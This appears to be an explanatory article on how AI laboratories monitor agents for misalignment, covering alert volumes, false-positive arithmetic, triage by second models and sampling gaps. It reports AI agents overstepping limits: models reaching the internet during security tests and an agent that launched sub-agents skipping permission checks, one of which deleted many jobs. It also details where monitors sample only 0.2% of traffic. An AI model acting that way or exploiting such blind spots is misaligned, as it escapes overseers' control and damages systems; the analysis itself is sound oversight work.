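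Customers who build their own products on OpenAI's models have fewer options. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag means only that an agent's actions need review, and the monitor may flag legitimate work. But a customer generally can't resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped. The alert identifies the request but gives at most a general category as the reason, and sometimes no reason. The customer then has to search their own records for evidence that the agent did nothing wrong. The monitor also works after the fact, so a harmful action may already be complete by the time the monitor stops the conversation.

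Stopping the work matters much less in a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If the alarm was false, the researchers can usually rerun the test, so the classifier can be sensitive even if that causes more false alarms.

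### How many alerts reach people

Laboratories use several automated checks to keep most alerts from reaching people. The outline of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four successive layers before any human response: probes of a model's internal activity, a review of its behaviour by a second model, an investigative agent, and a further automated investigation.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic also uses a second stage to remove false positives from its internal monitoring. This leaves its researchers about 50 trajectories (records of what an agent did during a task) to read each week. If each takes half an hour, that is about 25 hours of work.

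Readers can't tell from the figure of 50 a week how many of these cases were benign, or perhaps even how often agents misbehave. If the researchers read only as many cases as they have time for, the number would stay near 50 even if misconduct doubled. Readers could estimate precision if the researchers published how many cases they judged harmless, how many were real misconduct and how many they couldn't decide.

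A one-off search by Anthropic shows how much work the automated stages can save. After learning that models had reached real systems during security tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents the company already knew about. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 153,000 hours, or 74 years of full-time work.

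Almost all those flags were benign, because a web address is a poor sign of misconduct. The first stage searched for web addresses only to avoid missing anything, which is reasonable when a model does the second check, as long as that model recognizes the real cases.

### A day's alerts and the hours to read them

Suppose a laboratory's agents take a million actions a day, 20 of them seriously harmful. Its monitor has the error rates that Backslash Security cites for auto mode, so it wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of harmful ones. The monitor would raise about 4,000 false alerts and 17 true ones each day.

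At five minutes each, the alerts take about 335 hours to read. Five people working eight hours each have 40 hours, enough for 480 alerts. If they choose these at random, they will see about two of the 17 true ones. The first stage of auto mode alone, which wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, would produce about 85,000 false alerts a day, and the team would read fewer than 1% of them.

Now suppose that a second model dismisses 99% of the false alerts and passes on 90% of the true ones. The team then receives about 40 false alerts and 15 true ones a day. It could read them all in under five hours at the same speed, or spend more than 40 minutes on each. On these numbers, the team is clearly better off with the second model, even though it discards about two true alerts a day.

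Those two are hard to notice among nearly 4,000 dismissed alerts. If the team reads a random sample of 300, which takes 25 hours, it has only about a 15% chance of seeing either. A better test is to add known cases to the traffic. If the second model dismisses ten of 100 planted incidents, the team can estimate that it misses about 10%. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. Tests on known cases can still underestimate how many incidents a monitor misses, because a new kind of misconduct may look quite different from the examples.

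### What a quiet monitor can miss

A monitor may also raise no alert because it never examined the activity. Anthropic's internal monitors check all of some kinds of traffic but only a sample of the rest. One monitor checks 25% of the potentially consequential actions taken through common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. As ai.rud.is notes, the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, even a monitor that recognizes every harmful transcript has a 0.2% chance of catching an incident that appears in one transcript, and about a 2% chance if it appears in ten.

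A search that covers all the transcripts it receives can have the same problem. Anthropic's first search for models that had reached the internet left out a set of transcripts. The company noticed the omitted transcripts in August, while preparing material for an outside evaluator, and found the fourth incident in them.

In another case, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but there is no monitoring record to confirm this.
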